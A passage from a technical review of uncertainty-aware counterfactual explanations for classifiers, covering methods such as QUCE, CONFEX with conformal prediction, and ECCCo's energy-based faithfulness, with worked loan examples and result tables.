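| Feasibility (epistemic, at every step) | 63.1 | 60.5 |

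Sokol and colleagues conclude that the plausibility and connectedness conditions, which limit only epistemic uncertainty, bring counterfactuals closest to the data. The medians support this, but the advantage over having no condition is tiny. The plausibility condition cut the distance to the nearest real example from 63.9 to 5.0 on the Titanic passenger data, but increased it on six of the nine data sets. The connectedness condition was more dependable, reducing the distance on six data sets, though most of the gains were small.

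The conditions that include aleatoric uncertainty roughly doubled the distance to real examples. We would expect this from the linear loan model, since the easiest way to make a classifier more certain is to move away from its boundary, regardless of where the data are. This seems to be the best argument for splitting the uncertainty, because penalising only the epistemic part leaves out the push away from the boundary that a penalty on the total includes.

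The stand-in for closeness failed, as Sokol and colleagues had expected. On at least seven data sets, it put the counterfactual farther from the factual than using no condition did. The distance was 398 with it and 23 without it on the bank data, and 116 with it and 5 without it on the credit-risk data.

The remaining two scores separated the definitions less clearly. For discriminativeness, Sokol and colleagues built a simple classifier that gives each nearby real example the class of the factual or the counterfactual, whichever is closer, and measured its accuracy. The median accuracies for the conditions in the table were all between 0.75 and 0.77. They point out that the measure is also flawed, because a counterfactual close to the boundary can score well even though it is ambiguous by definition. For stability, they compared the counterfactuals of two similar inputs. They report that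 averaging over a ball improved this score, but the results by data set support the claim only weakly. The robustness condition made the two counterfactuals slightly more alike on five data sets, and the connectedness condition did so on only one.

### Uncertainty along the path

Feasibility depends on the route to the counterfactual as well as the counterfactual itself. Sokol and colleagues describe a good route as one that has low epistemic uncertainty throughout, ends where aleatoric uncertainty is low, and crosses the decision boundary only once, preferably where the classes overlap. They leave most of this idea to future work.

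*QUCE* (Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues, 2024) designs its search around the path from the factual to the counterfactual. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the negative log-probability of the target class, the squared distance from the factual, and the loss of a variational autoencoder at the candidate point. This loss is high if the autoencoder rebuilds the point badly or needs an unusual latent code for it. QUCE saves every intermediate point of the search as the path, then adds up the classifier's gradients along it to find how much each feature contributed to the total change in prediction. The contributions sum to that change. Gradients can be erratic where there are no data, so a path through empty regions gives unreliable contributions. QUCE also repeats the calculation for the points reached by adding and subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which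 gives each contribution a margin of uncertainty.

Duell and colleagues therefore use "uncertainty" to mean how badly a point fits a model of the data, which does not involve the classifier. QUCE is closer to the density methods than to the framework of Sokol and colleagues, and it has no separate term for ambiguity. It adds a measure of uncertainty along the whole route to the counterfactual.

The QUCE paper tests the method on seven data sets: five sets of synthetic cancer records, regional COVID-19 infection rates in the UK, and the Wisconsin breast-cancer measurements. For 100 held-out cases in each, it reports the average loss over 1,000 points along the path. QUCE's averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.91, while those of AGI, which follows gradients towards an adversarial example, ranged from 0.82 to 1.83. Most of the improvement came from choosing a better endpoint, since a straight line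 to QUCE's endpoint did almost as well as QUCE's path. The largest gap was on the COVID-19 data, where QUCE's path averaged 0.61 and the straight line 0.67. On one set of cancer records, the straight line was slightly better.

At the end of the path, QUCE had the lowest loss on all seven data sets, between 0.67 and 1.08. DiCE, a widely used method that returns several different counterfactuals, had 0.92 to 3.00. Because QUCE minimises this same loss, the result shows little more than that the optimiser worked. Another test, which did not use the autoencoder, checked whether the methods had identified the features that matter to the classifier. QUCE was best on three data sets and tied on a fourth, and no two methods differed by more than 0.03. Duell and colleagues assume that all features are continuous, and they set the three weights by hand. The path also consists of an optimiser's steps,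 which a person may not be able to carry out one after another.

### Refusing to explain

Zhu and colleagues check both kinds of uncertainty at the factual before searching for a counterfactual. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the counterfactual, and the person learns only that the model lacks training for such a case. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they offer one. If both are low, they instead use SHAP to show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They reason that an input deep inside its own class has a distant counterfactual but stable importance scores.

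They tested the choice between the two explanations on ten small tabular data sets, with a classifier that looks at the seven nearest training examples. The counterfactual was simply the nearest training example of another class. They then calculated the rank correlation between aleatoric uncertainty at the factual and the distance to this counterfactual, which should be negative:

- An estimator based on the labels of the seven nearest neighbours gave −0.45 to −0.89.
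- One based on distances to the centre of each class gave −0.04 to −0.73.
- The entropy split of a random forest gave −0.07 to −0.69 on eight data sets, but +0.15 and +0.30 on the other two.

The first result follows partly from the method's construction. If a point's seven nearest neighbours have mixed labels, at least one belongs to another class, so the counterfactual is bound to be close. The random forest is a fairer test, and its correlations were weak on about half the data sets.

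They also checked whether the importance scores become less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rises. With the neighbour-based estimator, this relationship grew stronger on eight of the ten data sets after they removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. On the wine data, the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the random forest, the relationship grew stronger on four data sets and weaker on five. Removing these cases can thus strengthen or weaken the relationship, depending on the uncertainty estimator.

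The evidence for refusing consists of two examples. One is a piece of glass whose barium content and refractive index, the features SHAP ranked highest, were far from those in the training data. The other is a digit image whose counterfactual made no sense, from a network deliberately trained on only 2,000 images. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) offer broader support in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Across four tabular data sets, five model architectures and four explanation methods, explanations were less stable and less faithful to the model where epistemic uncertainty was higher. They propose using the epistemic uncertainty estimate to decide which cases should get a computationally intensive explanation method and which to postpone.

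Refusal disadvantages the person concerned, and people with unusual profiles would be the most likely to get no counterfactual. After the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lender in the European Union probably could not reply only that its model lacked data.

### The split is only as good as the estimator

Separate penalties achieve nothing if the epistemic estimate is close to zero everywhere. When Sokol and colleagues replaced DARE with an ordinary deep ensemble, the members were so alike that nearly all the uncertainty counted as aleatoric. On the housing data, the distance to the nearest real example was 19.39 whether they applied no condition, the plausibility condition or the connectedness condition. Adversarially trained ensembles, which Schut and colleagues had used, also gave nearly the same results for most of the definitions. The entropy formulas are unlikely to be the cause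 of the low epistemic estimates, because with 20 members the limit that Christensen and colleagues derived applies only where aleatoric uncertainty is below 0.035 nats.

The opposite failure occurs when the epistemic estimate varies but ranks points in the same order as the aleatoric one, so that $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are in effect two weights on a single penalty. *Position* reviews near-perfect correlations between the two estimates, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with rank correlations of at least 0.88. In the latter paper's tests, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch, which suggests that it depends heavily on training.

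One response is to build the separation into the network. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of parameters to predict errors that more data could reduce and another to predict ambiguity in the labels that more data would not remove. This considerably lowered the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse.

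Sokol and colleagues prefer models with a known, interpretable form, such as linear models and decision trees. They argue that uncertainty always depends on assumptions about the model, which can be examined only if they are explicit. A decision tree, for example, divides the feature space into boxes, and the outermost boxes extend indefinitely. Closing them off where the data end can greatly change both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. Similarly, giving a linear model an extra background class for regions without data makes the counterfactual bend towards the data instead of going straight across the boundary. In their view, explainers are often complicated because they make up for defects in the models, and it would be better to fix the models.

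The loan example shows the limits of this reply. A bank that knows its model is linear can recognise that the model's confidence at (5, 5) is an extrapolation, but that knowledge does not correct the confidence. The background class corrects it by describing where the data lie, much like the noise class that Tan and colleagues add to a classifier. Sokol and colleagues also concede that interpretable models lack dedicated techniques for estimating the two kinds of uncertainty reliably, and that substitutes are largely unavoidable for systems already in use. Their own experiments used ensembles of neural networks, so they have yet to test the models they recommend.

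## Can conformal prediction guarantee a low-uncertainty counterfactual?

Uncertainty estimates from ensembles and density models are only as good as the assumptions behind them. *Conformal prediction* supports a more modest claim with fewer assumptions. It uses a classifier's results on held-out data to turn each prediction into a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, even if the classifier is poor. Altmeyer and colleagues added a penalty on the size of this set to a gradient search for counterfactuals, which encourages a single label but does not require one. Bilkhoo and colleagues later required the set to contain exactly one label.

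### From held-out applicants to a set of labels

Suppose a bank has 99 past applicants whose outcomes it knows and whose records it did not use to train its classifier. These are its calibration data. It wants label sets that miss the true label at most 10% of the time, which means an error rate $\alpha$ of 0.1. The usual procedure, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when the label $y$ looks wrong for the input $x$. Bilkhoo and colleagues take the classifier's highest raw output for any other class and subtract its raw output for $y$. In the two-class loan model, if the log-odds of approval are $z$, the score is $-z$ for "approve" and $z$ for "deny".
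2. Compute the score of every calibration applicant with the true label. An approved applicant with log-odds of 2 scores −2, and a rejected one with the same log-odds scores 2.
3. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $q$. With 99 applicants this is position $0.9 \times 100$, the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new applicant, put every label with a score of at most $q$ in the set.

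If $q$ is 1, an applicant with log-odds above 1 gets the set {approve}, and one with log-odds below −1 gets {deny}. Anyone in between gets both labels, meaning neither can be ruled out.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 99, her true-label score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9. This guarantee needs only *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 100 applicants is equally likely. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (Adams, Reinert and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The upper limit assumes that no scores tie.

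This coverage is an average over everyone who might apply. Hore and Barber (2023) point out in *Conformal prediction with local weights* that a medical prediction method with 90% coverage overall may have much lower coverage among patients over 50.

### The nearest point with a single label

The method of Bilkhoo and colleagues, CONFEX, looks for

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = \{y^{+}\},$$

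where $C(x')$ is the label set at $x'$. The predicted class always has the lowest score, so a point with this set is automatically valid. Its distance can therefore never be smaller than that of the nearest valid counterfactual.

CONFEX uses an exact solver for *mixed-integer linear programming*, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is possible for networks and trees built from linear pieces. A ReLU unit needs one variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and the rest of the network is linear. The score is a difference between raw outputs, so the solver can handle it too. The solver also accepts other constraints, such as keeping certain features fixed. Large models are a problem because the number of variables grows with the network.

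The simplest version, CONFEX-Naive, uses one threshold $q$ for all inputs. With two classes, this amounts to requiring a minimum confidence, and conformal prediction only chooses the level. If $q$ is 1, the prediction set is {approve} exactly when the log-odds exceed 1, which means a probability above 0.73. For the applicant at (0, 0), the nearest such point is just past (1.5, 1.5), which is no closer to the centre of the approved applicants than (1, 1) was.

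Counterintuitively, accepting a higher error rate can also make the condition stricter. This happens when the classifier is right more often than the required coverage, because $q$ is then negative and some inputs get an empty set. On the Give Me Some Credit data, where the network was right about 93.5% of the time, the naive counterfactuals were on average 0.04 from the original at an error rate of 0.05, but 0.09 at an error rate of 0.1.

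### Why a searched-for point loses the guarantee

The counting argument applies only if the new applicant comes from the same population as the calibration applicants, but an optimiser chose the counterfactual for being close to a rejected applicant and having a label set without "deny". The classifier may be overconfident at exactly such points. In the two-dimensional example from Bilkhoo and colleagues, CONFEX-Naive put the counterfactual in an empty area.

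To guarantee a low-uncertainty counterfactual, conformal prediction's coverage would have to hold at every input, including the one the optimiser picks. When features vary continuously, this is impossible without further assumptions, unless the method returns uninformative sets. No two applicants are exactly alike, so the data cannot show how often the classifier errs at one exact profile. Hore and Barber use age to illustrate a compromise. One cannot guarantee 90% coverage for patients aged exactly 25.75, but one may be able to guarantee it on average over a five-year age range.

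### Thresholds from nearby records

CONFEX therefore replaces the single threshold with a local one, computed from the calibration records near the candidate. CONFEX-LCP, the first of its two local versions, uses the records within a distance $h$, called the *bandwidth*, of each candidate. If there are $m$ such records, the threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest value among their $m$ scores and one infinite score, which stands for the candidate's own unknown score.

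The neighbourhood moves with the candidate, so the solver must decide for every calibration record whether it is inside. This takes at least one extra whole-number variable per record and is too slow for large calibration sets. Bilkhoo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a second version, CONFEX-Tree, which does this work in advance:

1. Split the calibration records by some or all of their categorical features, such as type of employment.
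2. Within each group, find the numerical feature with the widest range and cut the records at the midpoint of that range.
3. Repeat on each half until no feature in a box has a range of $h$ or more.
4. Store a threshold for each box, computed from the records inside it, and the box's midpoint.
5. During the search, look up the candidate's box. If the candidate is more than $h/2$ from the midpoint on any feature, set the threshold to infinity, which puts every label in the set and rules the candidate out.

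Among new people who fall in a given box of the tree, the label sets are guaranteed to contain the true label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. Strictly, this result is for groups fixed before looking at the calibration data, whereas the tree uses the positions of the calibration records (though not their labels) to place its cuts. The effect is probably small.

CONFEX-LCP has a more serious gap. Its guarantee applies to another person drawn at random from the neighbourhood of a point fixed in advance, but the method recomputes the threshold at every candidate. Hore and Barber call this kind of local threshold "baseLCP" and report earlier proofs that even its average coverage can be arbitrarily high or low. One repair adjusts the required level to correct the average coverage. Hore and Barber's own repair centres the neighbourhood on a random point near the input. *Theoretical Foundations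 of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this randomised version has a simple, explicit guarantee of approximate local coverage, whereas proofs for the ordinary localised method need strong technical conditions. CONFEX-LCP uses neither repair, so the tree's guarantee is better supported, and its search is also faster.

### How locality enforces data support

The infinite score is what ties the method to the data. If the chosen position in the list is the last one, the threshold is infinite, every label enters the set, and no counterfactual can be there. A finite threshold requires

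$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil \le m, \quad \text{which means} \quad m \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A neighbourhood therefore needs at least 9 calibration records at an error rate of 0.1, 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01 before any point in it can have a single label, however confident the classifier is.

Suppose the bank's calibration data contain 900 rejected applicants around (0, 0) and 100 approved ones around (3, −0.5), each group with a spread of one unit. Let the neighbours of a point be the records within half a unit of it on each feature. The expected numbers are:

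| Point | Approved neighbours | Rejected neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| (4.0, 3.2), where the ensemble search ended | 0.02 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5), the naive conformal result | 0.8 | 16.6 |
| (3, −0.5), the centre of the approved cluster | 14.7 | 1.8 |

At an error rate of 0.1, the rule excludes (4.0, 3.2), which met the 0.99 confidence threshold. At an error rate of 0.01, it excludes all three. The bank would need about 6,000 calibration records to expect 99 neighbours even at the centre of its approved applicants.

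This support depends on the infinite score, which the published algorithms leave out. Bilkhoo and colleagues include it in their definition of the local threshold, but their tree algorithm and their encoding of CONFEX-LCP both use the plain quantile of the scores in each box. With a plain quantile, a box with one correctly classified record would have a finite threshold, so the minimum of nine records would no longer apply.

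The results suggest that the experiments did include the infinite score. On the German Credit data, with a bandwidth of 0.05 times the median distance between records, CONFEX found counterfactuals for a network at an error rate of 0.1 but failed for every input at an error rate of 0.05. With a plain quantile, the threshold in a box of up to nine records would be the highest score at either error rate, so changing the rate should have made little difference. Anyone who reimplements the tree from the published steps should add the infinite score.

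### The coverage test

Nobody knows the true label of an invented input, so Bilkhoo and colleagues tested coverage on real ones. For each test input, they found the closest other test point whose label set contained only the target class, and checked that point's true label. Each chosen set has one label, so coverage is the share of chosen points that belong to the target class. This is probably easier than the real task, where a solver can place points anywhere.

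The table gives this share for neural networks at an error rate of 0.1, where the target is 90%. Each figure is an average of two runs.

| Data | One global threshold | Tree, bandwidth 0.05 | Tree, bandwidth 0.1 | Tree, bandwidth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 71% | 100% | 94% | 69% |
| German Credit | 56% | no single-label sets | 100% | 98% |
| Adult Income | 77% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
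| Give Me Some Credit | 86% | 14% | 39% | 53% |

The global threshold missed the target on all four data sets, as expected from the exchangeability argument. On the housing data, which Bilkhoo and colleagues discuss in their main text, the tree reached the target at small bandwidths but lost its advantage as the boxes grew. They conclude that localised thresholds succeed if the bandwidth is well chosen. The German Credit results partly support this, but the share dropped to 39% at a bandwidth of 0.3.

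The other two data sets don't support that conclusion. On Adult Income, no bandwidth brought the share above about 80%. On Give Me Some Credit, the tree did much worse than the global threshold, and did worst at the smallest bandwidth. The figures are noisy because many inputs can share the same closest point, so a few test points may decide the result. But a random forest on the same data had an even lower share, 6%, at a bandwidth of 0.05.

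At an error rate of 0.01, the housing test produced no figures for bandwidths up to 0.15 because no test point had a single-label set. On German Credit, the network had no single-label sets until the bandwidth reached 0.7, and the forest had none at any bandwidth tried. The minimum of 99 records per box explains this well, since German Credit has only 1,000 records and the calibration set is a fifth of them.

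### Why a valid guarantee allows a wrong counterfactual

The 14% on Give Me Some Credit occurred even though the tree's sets contained the true label for 99% of all test points. Both figures can be right because the guarantee counts sets with two labels, which are never wrong. Bilkhoo and colleagues do not discuss this, but for any group of people the guarantee implies only that

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one label}) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

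If a quarter of the people in a box have single-label sets, an error rate of 0.1 for the box allows up to 40% of those sets (0.1/0.25) to be wrong. If a tenth or fewer have them, the bound allows all of them to be wrong. Every CONFEX counterfactual has a single-label set, so the error rate among single-label sets is the one that matters to the person who gets a counterfactual. On Give Me Some Credit, few borrowers default, so most searches were probably for the rare person whom the model confidently expected to default.

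The loan example shows how this can happen inside one box. Suppose the box where both features lie between 1 and 2 holds 17 calibration records, all of rejected applicants. The classifier fits badly there and gives most of them positive log-odds of approval, the highest being 1.5. With 17 records and an error rate of 0.1, the threshold is the highest score, 1.5, so every point in the box with log-odds above 1.5 gets the set {approve}. At one such point, (1.76, 1.76), the classifier gives an 82% chance of approval, but in the population described above, only about 8% of people with that profile were approved.

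The guarantee still holds in this box. A new applicant drawn at random has only a 1 in 18 chance of scoring higher than all 17 records, and everyone else gets a set that includes "deny". But the search deliberately looks for points that score higher than all 17. The rule requires the candidate to have neighbours, but they need not belong to the target class, and the candidate can pass by being more extreme than they are.

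This may have happened on the housing data at an error rate of 0.01 and a bandwidth of 0.05, where the search returned counterfactuals for the network although no test point had a single-label set. The local outlier factor classed all of these counterfactuals as outliers. Bilkhoo and colleagues conjecture that the method had localised on outlying records. If the experiments included the infinite score, however, each box the method used held at least 99 records, so a few isolated records could not be the cause. More likely, the solver chose points in an empty corner of a populated box, where the network was more confident than it was for any real record.

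Bilkhoo and colleagues use the bandwidth to address the general problem of averaging. They claim only approximate coverage at a point, note that smaller boxes make the approximation finer, and recommend choosing the bandwidth with domain knowledge or a validation set. This helps, but each box needs a minimum number of records, which limits how small it can be. On Give Me Some Credit, smaller boxes made the results worse. A bank could instead repeat the coverage test on its own validation data and use the share of correct single-label sets to estimate reliability. This would measure reliability on similar points but wouldn't guarantee it for the counterfactual the bank gives the applicant.

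### Conformal thresholds for premiums, outliers and a person's own knowledge

For numerical outputs, conformal prediction gives an interval instead of a label set. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) apply it to insurance in *From Explaining to Enabling*, using 57,832 real flood claims from Florida and 98,058 synthetic policies based on driving data. They accept a recommendation only if both the predicted cost and the upper end of the interval are within the target range. For one flood policyholder, moving the insured contents to an upper floor lowered the predicted loss ratio (claims relative to the amount insured or paid) from 0.46 to 0.31. The 80% upper bound after the move was 0.56, so the apparent saving could be model error.

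They are more explicit than Bilkhoo and colleagues about what the constraint guarantees. It limits how often a profile both passes the test and misses the target, and only if the recommended profiles come from the same population as the calibration data. This is again a joint rate, not the failure rate among profiles that pass. On the driving data, between 0.2% and 3.8% of the recommendations from four search methods passed at 80% confidence. If those recommendations came from the calibration population, the 20% limit would be met even if every accepted one failed. The low pass rate may be the more useful finding, since it means that almost all the recommendations relied on predictions too uncertain to justify promising a saving. Maalej and Johansson (2026) also generate counterfactuals for conformal intervals but, according to Fernandes Machado and Huang, evaluate plausibility and the difficulty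 of the prediction, not whether the person could act on the result.

Another option is to calibrate a measure of how unusual an input is, which addresses data support directly. Ali (2026) does this in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* with three outlier detectors. Each has a threshold that about 95% of ordinary inputs pass, and the strictest version of the search accepts only points that pass all three. The guarantee bounds how many real people each detector would wrongly exclude, but not how many unrealistic counterfactuals get through. Together, the three detectors could wrongly exclude up to 15% of real people.

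Ali checked the accepted counterfactuals with two detectors that the search had not used, which is a fairer test than reusing the same ones. On Give Me Some Credit, one of these detectors flagged 56% of the counterfactuals from the unrestricted search and 13% of those from the strictest version. But the strictest version found counterfactuals for only 32% of people, compared with 92% for the unrestricted search, and it dropped many of the difficult cases. Among the 540 cases that both searches solved, the flag rate fell by only 17 percentage points. On Adult Income, the success rate fell much less, from 60% to 54%, but the improvement was also smaller.

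Adams and colleagues use conformal intervals for the opposite purpose, to find counterfactuals that a person is uncertain about. In their setting, a bank keeps its classifier private, and a customer knows only a few inputs and their scores, such as those from her own past applications. If her £1,000 loans were approved and her £2,000 loan was refused, she learns little from being told that £1,000 would have been approved. A counterfactual near £2,000 with a different loan purpose or credit rating would tell her more.

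Their method, CPICF, represents her knowledge by training a model of the same type as the bank's on only the examples she has seen. Label sets are too coarse here, since with two classes a set can hold only one label or both, so the method computes a conformal interval for the predicted probability. It then minimises

$$\frac{1}{\text{interval width at } x'} + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

over points that the bank's classifier assigns to the other class, where $\lambda$ is the weight on distance. A wide interval lowers the first term, so the search favours nearby points where her model is least certain. The uncertainty belongs to the model of the customer and not to the bank's classifier, so CPICF could return a profile that the bank has seen thousands of times. It could equally return one that nobody has, because nothing in the objective asks for data support. Bilkhoo and colleagues also point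 out that the method keeps no formal conformal guarantee.

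## Does a realistic counterfactual still describe the model?

The most realistic counterfactuals in the comparisons so far often came from searches that use a second model, such as REVISE, which returns only inputs that a generative model can produce. Altmeyer and colleagues object that such a counterfactual may reflect the second model more than the classifier and may hide the classifier's faults. Their example is the handwritten 9 that three searches turned into a 7. Their argument runs as follows:

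1. All three images are valid. A counterfactual search queries the classifier directly, so its result cannot misstate the classifier's output at that point. Altmeyer and colleagues call this full *fidelity*.
2. The three images look very different, from a barely altered 9 to REVISE's convincing 7. Fidelity is the same for all three, so it cannot show which one best describes what the classifier treats as a 7.
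3. Something else therefore has to choose among the valid images. In REVISE, the variational autoencoder does so, and its training does not involve the classifier.
4. Someone who sees only the convincing 7 will think that the classifier recognises sevens much as people do, although it also labels a barely altered 9 as a 7.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the experiments support the third. On housing and consumer-credit data, REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally realistic for two differently trained classifiers, so nobody could have used them to tell the classifiers apart.

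The fourth premise is about what a reader infers. The classifier does label REVISE's image as a 7, so the image misleads only readers who assume it is typical of inputs with that label, as many probably would.

### What a classifier has learned about a class

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish *plausibility* from *faithfulness*. A counterfactual is plausible if it is drawn from the target class's true distribution, $p(x \mid y^+)$, and faithful if it is drawn from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, has implicitly learned for that class.

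It isn't obvious that a classifier has learned any distribution of inputs, since it outputs only class probabilities. The idea comes from Grathwohl and colleagues, who reinterpreted the scores that a classifier computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. These scores are called *logits*. If $z_y(x)$ is the logit of class $y$, one can define a joint distribution of inputs and classes as

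$$p_\theta(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Calculating the probability of each class at a given $x$ from this formula gives back the usual softmax output, so the definition agrees with the classifier. It also implies that

$$p_\theta(x \mid y) \propto e^{z_y(x)} = e^{-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y)}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y) = -z_y(x).$$

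The quantity $\mathcal{E}_\theta$ is called the *energy*, a term from physics, where states with low energy are more probable. An input has low energy for the class "7" if the classifier gives that class a high logit.

Nobody needs to know $Z$ to draw samples from this distribution. One starts at a random point $x_0$ and repeats the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\phi}{2}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \sigma r_j,$$

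where $r_j$ is random noise. Each step moves the point towards lower energy and then shifts it slightly at random. After many steps, the points should be spread as the distribution requires, provided the steps are small and the noise has the matching size. This procedure is called Langevin sampling.

Altmeyer and colleagues measure a counterfactual's *unfaithfulness* as its average distance to a set of these samples, just as they measure its implausibility by its distance to real examples of the target class. On real data they drew ten samples for each counterfactual, with 500 steps, step size $\phi = 2$ and noise $\sigma = 0.01$. In theory, that step size requires noise of about 1.41, 140 times larger. Small noise is common because it speeds up sampling, but it makes the samples collect near points of lowest energy. In effect, the measure is a counterfactual's average distance to a few inputs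 with very high logits for the target class.

### The ECCCo search

Their method, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), minimises four terms:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell(f(x'), y^+) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are the classification loss and the distance from the factual, as in the Wachter search. The third lowers the energy for the target class to make the counterfactual faithful. The search does not need the Langevin samples, because the weights stay fixed and the gradient of the logit is enough to guide it.

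The fourth term penalises uncertainty, measured by the size of the conformal label set. Gradient descent can't use a label that is simply in or out of the set, so a smooth function gives each label $y$ a degree of membership $C_y(x')$ between 0 and 1. The penalty is

$$\Omega(x') = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_y C_y(x') - \kappa\Bigr).$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the penalty is zero when the label memberships sum to one or less. Unlike the Schut search, it places no conditions on how the classifier was trained, though it needs a calibration set. A variant, ECCCo+, searches over the data's main directions of variation instead of the original features.

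### Results on two kinds of classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues tested these methods on three synthetic, three tabular and two image data sets. The classifiers included ordinary networks and *joint energy models*, which are networks trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic examples of each class. The table shows results for ensembles of five on two tabular data sets. Lower values are better.

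| Data | Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | Wachter search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Consumer credit | Wachter search | 4.10 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
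| | REVISE | 4.09 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| | ECCCo | 3.84 | 2.13 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 0.70 |

On the joint energy models, ECCCo improved on the Wachter search in both respects. REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo on housing and more faithful on credit, so using a second model of the data did not reduce faithfulness when the classifier had learned the data well.

On the ordinary ensembles, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by only 6% to 9% relative to the Wachter search, and its counterfactuals were much farther from real examples, more than twice as far on the credit data. Altmeyer and colleagues see this as the method working properly. They conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations, so an implausible counterfactual indicates a problem with the classifier.

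The digit results followed the same pattern. For an ordinary network, ECCCo had the best faithfulness score and the worst plausibility score of the five methods, but the faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248. The plausibility scores also did not match visual inspection, since REVISE scored slightly better than ECCCo+ but Altmeyer and colleagues found the ECCCo+ images much better when they looked at them.

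ECCCo's faithfulness comes almost entirely from the energy term. For the ordinary ensemble on housing data, removing the conformal penalty changed unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 3.70. Removing the energy term instead raised it to 4.03, almost the same as the Wachter search. These figures don't support Altmeyer and colleagues' claim that minimising uncertainty plays an important role in faithfulness. The later training paper omits the penalty.

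ECCCo did reach the target class more often than REVISE on these two data sets: at least 99% of its counterfactuals were valid, compared with 60% to 74% of REVISE's. The table's averages include only the valid counterfactuals.

### Is the energy a good guide to the data?

The argument for ECCCo depends on the energy reflecting what the classifier has learned about its inputs. This is doubtful for an ordinary classifier, because its training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function of $x$ to every class's logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but can change the energy, and so the distribution it defines over inputs.

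The loan model illustrates the problem. Its log-odds, $x_1 + x_2 - 2$, are the difference between the logits of "approve" and "deny". All the following pairs of logits have that difference:

| Logit for "approve" | Logit for "deny" | Most typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2-2)$ | $-\tfrac12(x_1+x_2-2)$ | None, since the density rises without limit |
| The one above, minus $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | The one above, minus $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | (0.5, 0.5), whom the bank would reject |
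| $-\tfrac12 \times$ squared distance from (3, −0.5) | The "approve" logit, minus $(x_1+x_2-2)$ | (3, −0.5), the centre of the real cluster |

The three versions give every applicant the same probability of approval, so nobody could use the bank's decisions to tell them apart. A trained network has one particular set of logits, but the classification loss does not favor the set that matches the data. Which set the network learns therefore depends on things like its design and starting weights.

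The first version is the simplest way to write a logistic regression, but it does not define a distribution. With the settings above, 500 Langevin steps would move a sample up by about 250 standard deviations on both features, unless something limits the features' range. ReLU networks can have the same problem, because a logit that is rising far from the data keeps rising without limit.

For this version, lowering the energy is the same as raising the model's confidence. With the classification loss and a weight of 0.1 on the sum of absolute changes, the search stops at an approval probability of 0.90, for example at (2.10, 2.10). Adding the energy with a weight of 0.1, the value Altmeyer and colleagues used on most of their data, moves the stopping point to (2.47, 2.47). The probability there is 0.95, but the point is farther from the approved applicants. With an energy weight of 0.2, the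 search never stops. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots, and they suggest an extra penalty on very large energies to prevent it.

One of the paper's synthetic tests resembles the loan example. The data are two separate clusters, and an ordinary network classified 99% of test points correctly. For that network, the Wachter search ended at an average distance of 0.07 from real target examples, and ECCCo ended at 0.31. For a joint energy model, ECCCo ended closer than the Wachter search (0.19 against 0.24).

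Joint energy models avoid the arbitrariness because their training adds a second loss, which lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples from the model. This ties the logits to the data and gives faithfulness a clear meaning. If ECCCo produces an implausible counterfactual for an ordinary classifier, the classifier may have learned wrongly what the class looks like, or its training may never have required it to learn this.

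Implausible counterfactuals do not mean that a model predicts poorly. The ordinary network was more accurate than the joint energy model on both housing data (88% against 86%) and digits (95% against 84%). But the classifier does assign ECCCo's valid counterfactuals to the target class, however absurd they look, so they are evidence of real weaknesses. It is less certain that they are typical of what the classifier has learned.

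### Training the model to have realistic counterfactuals

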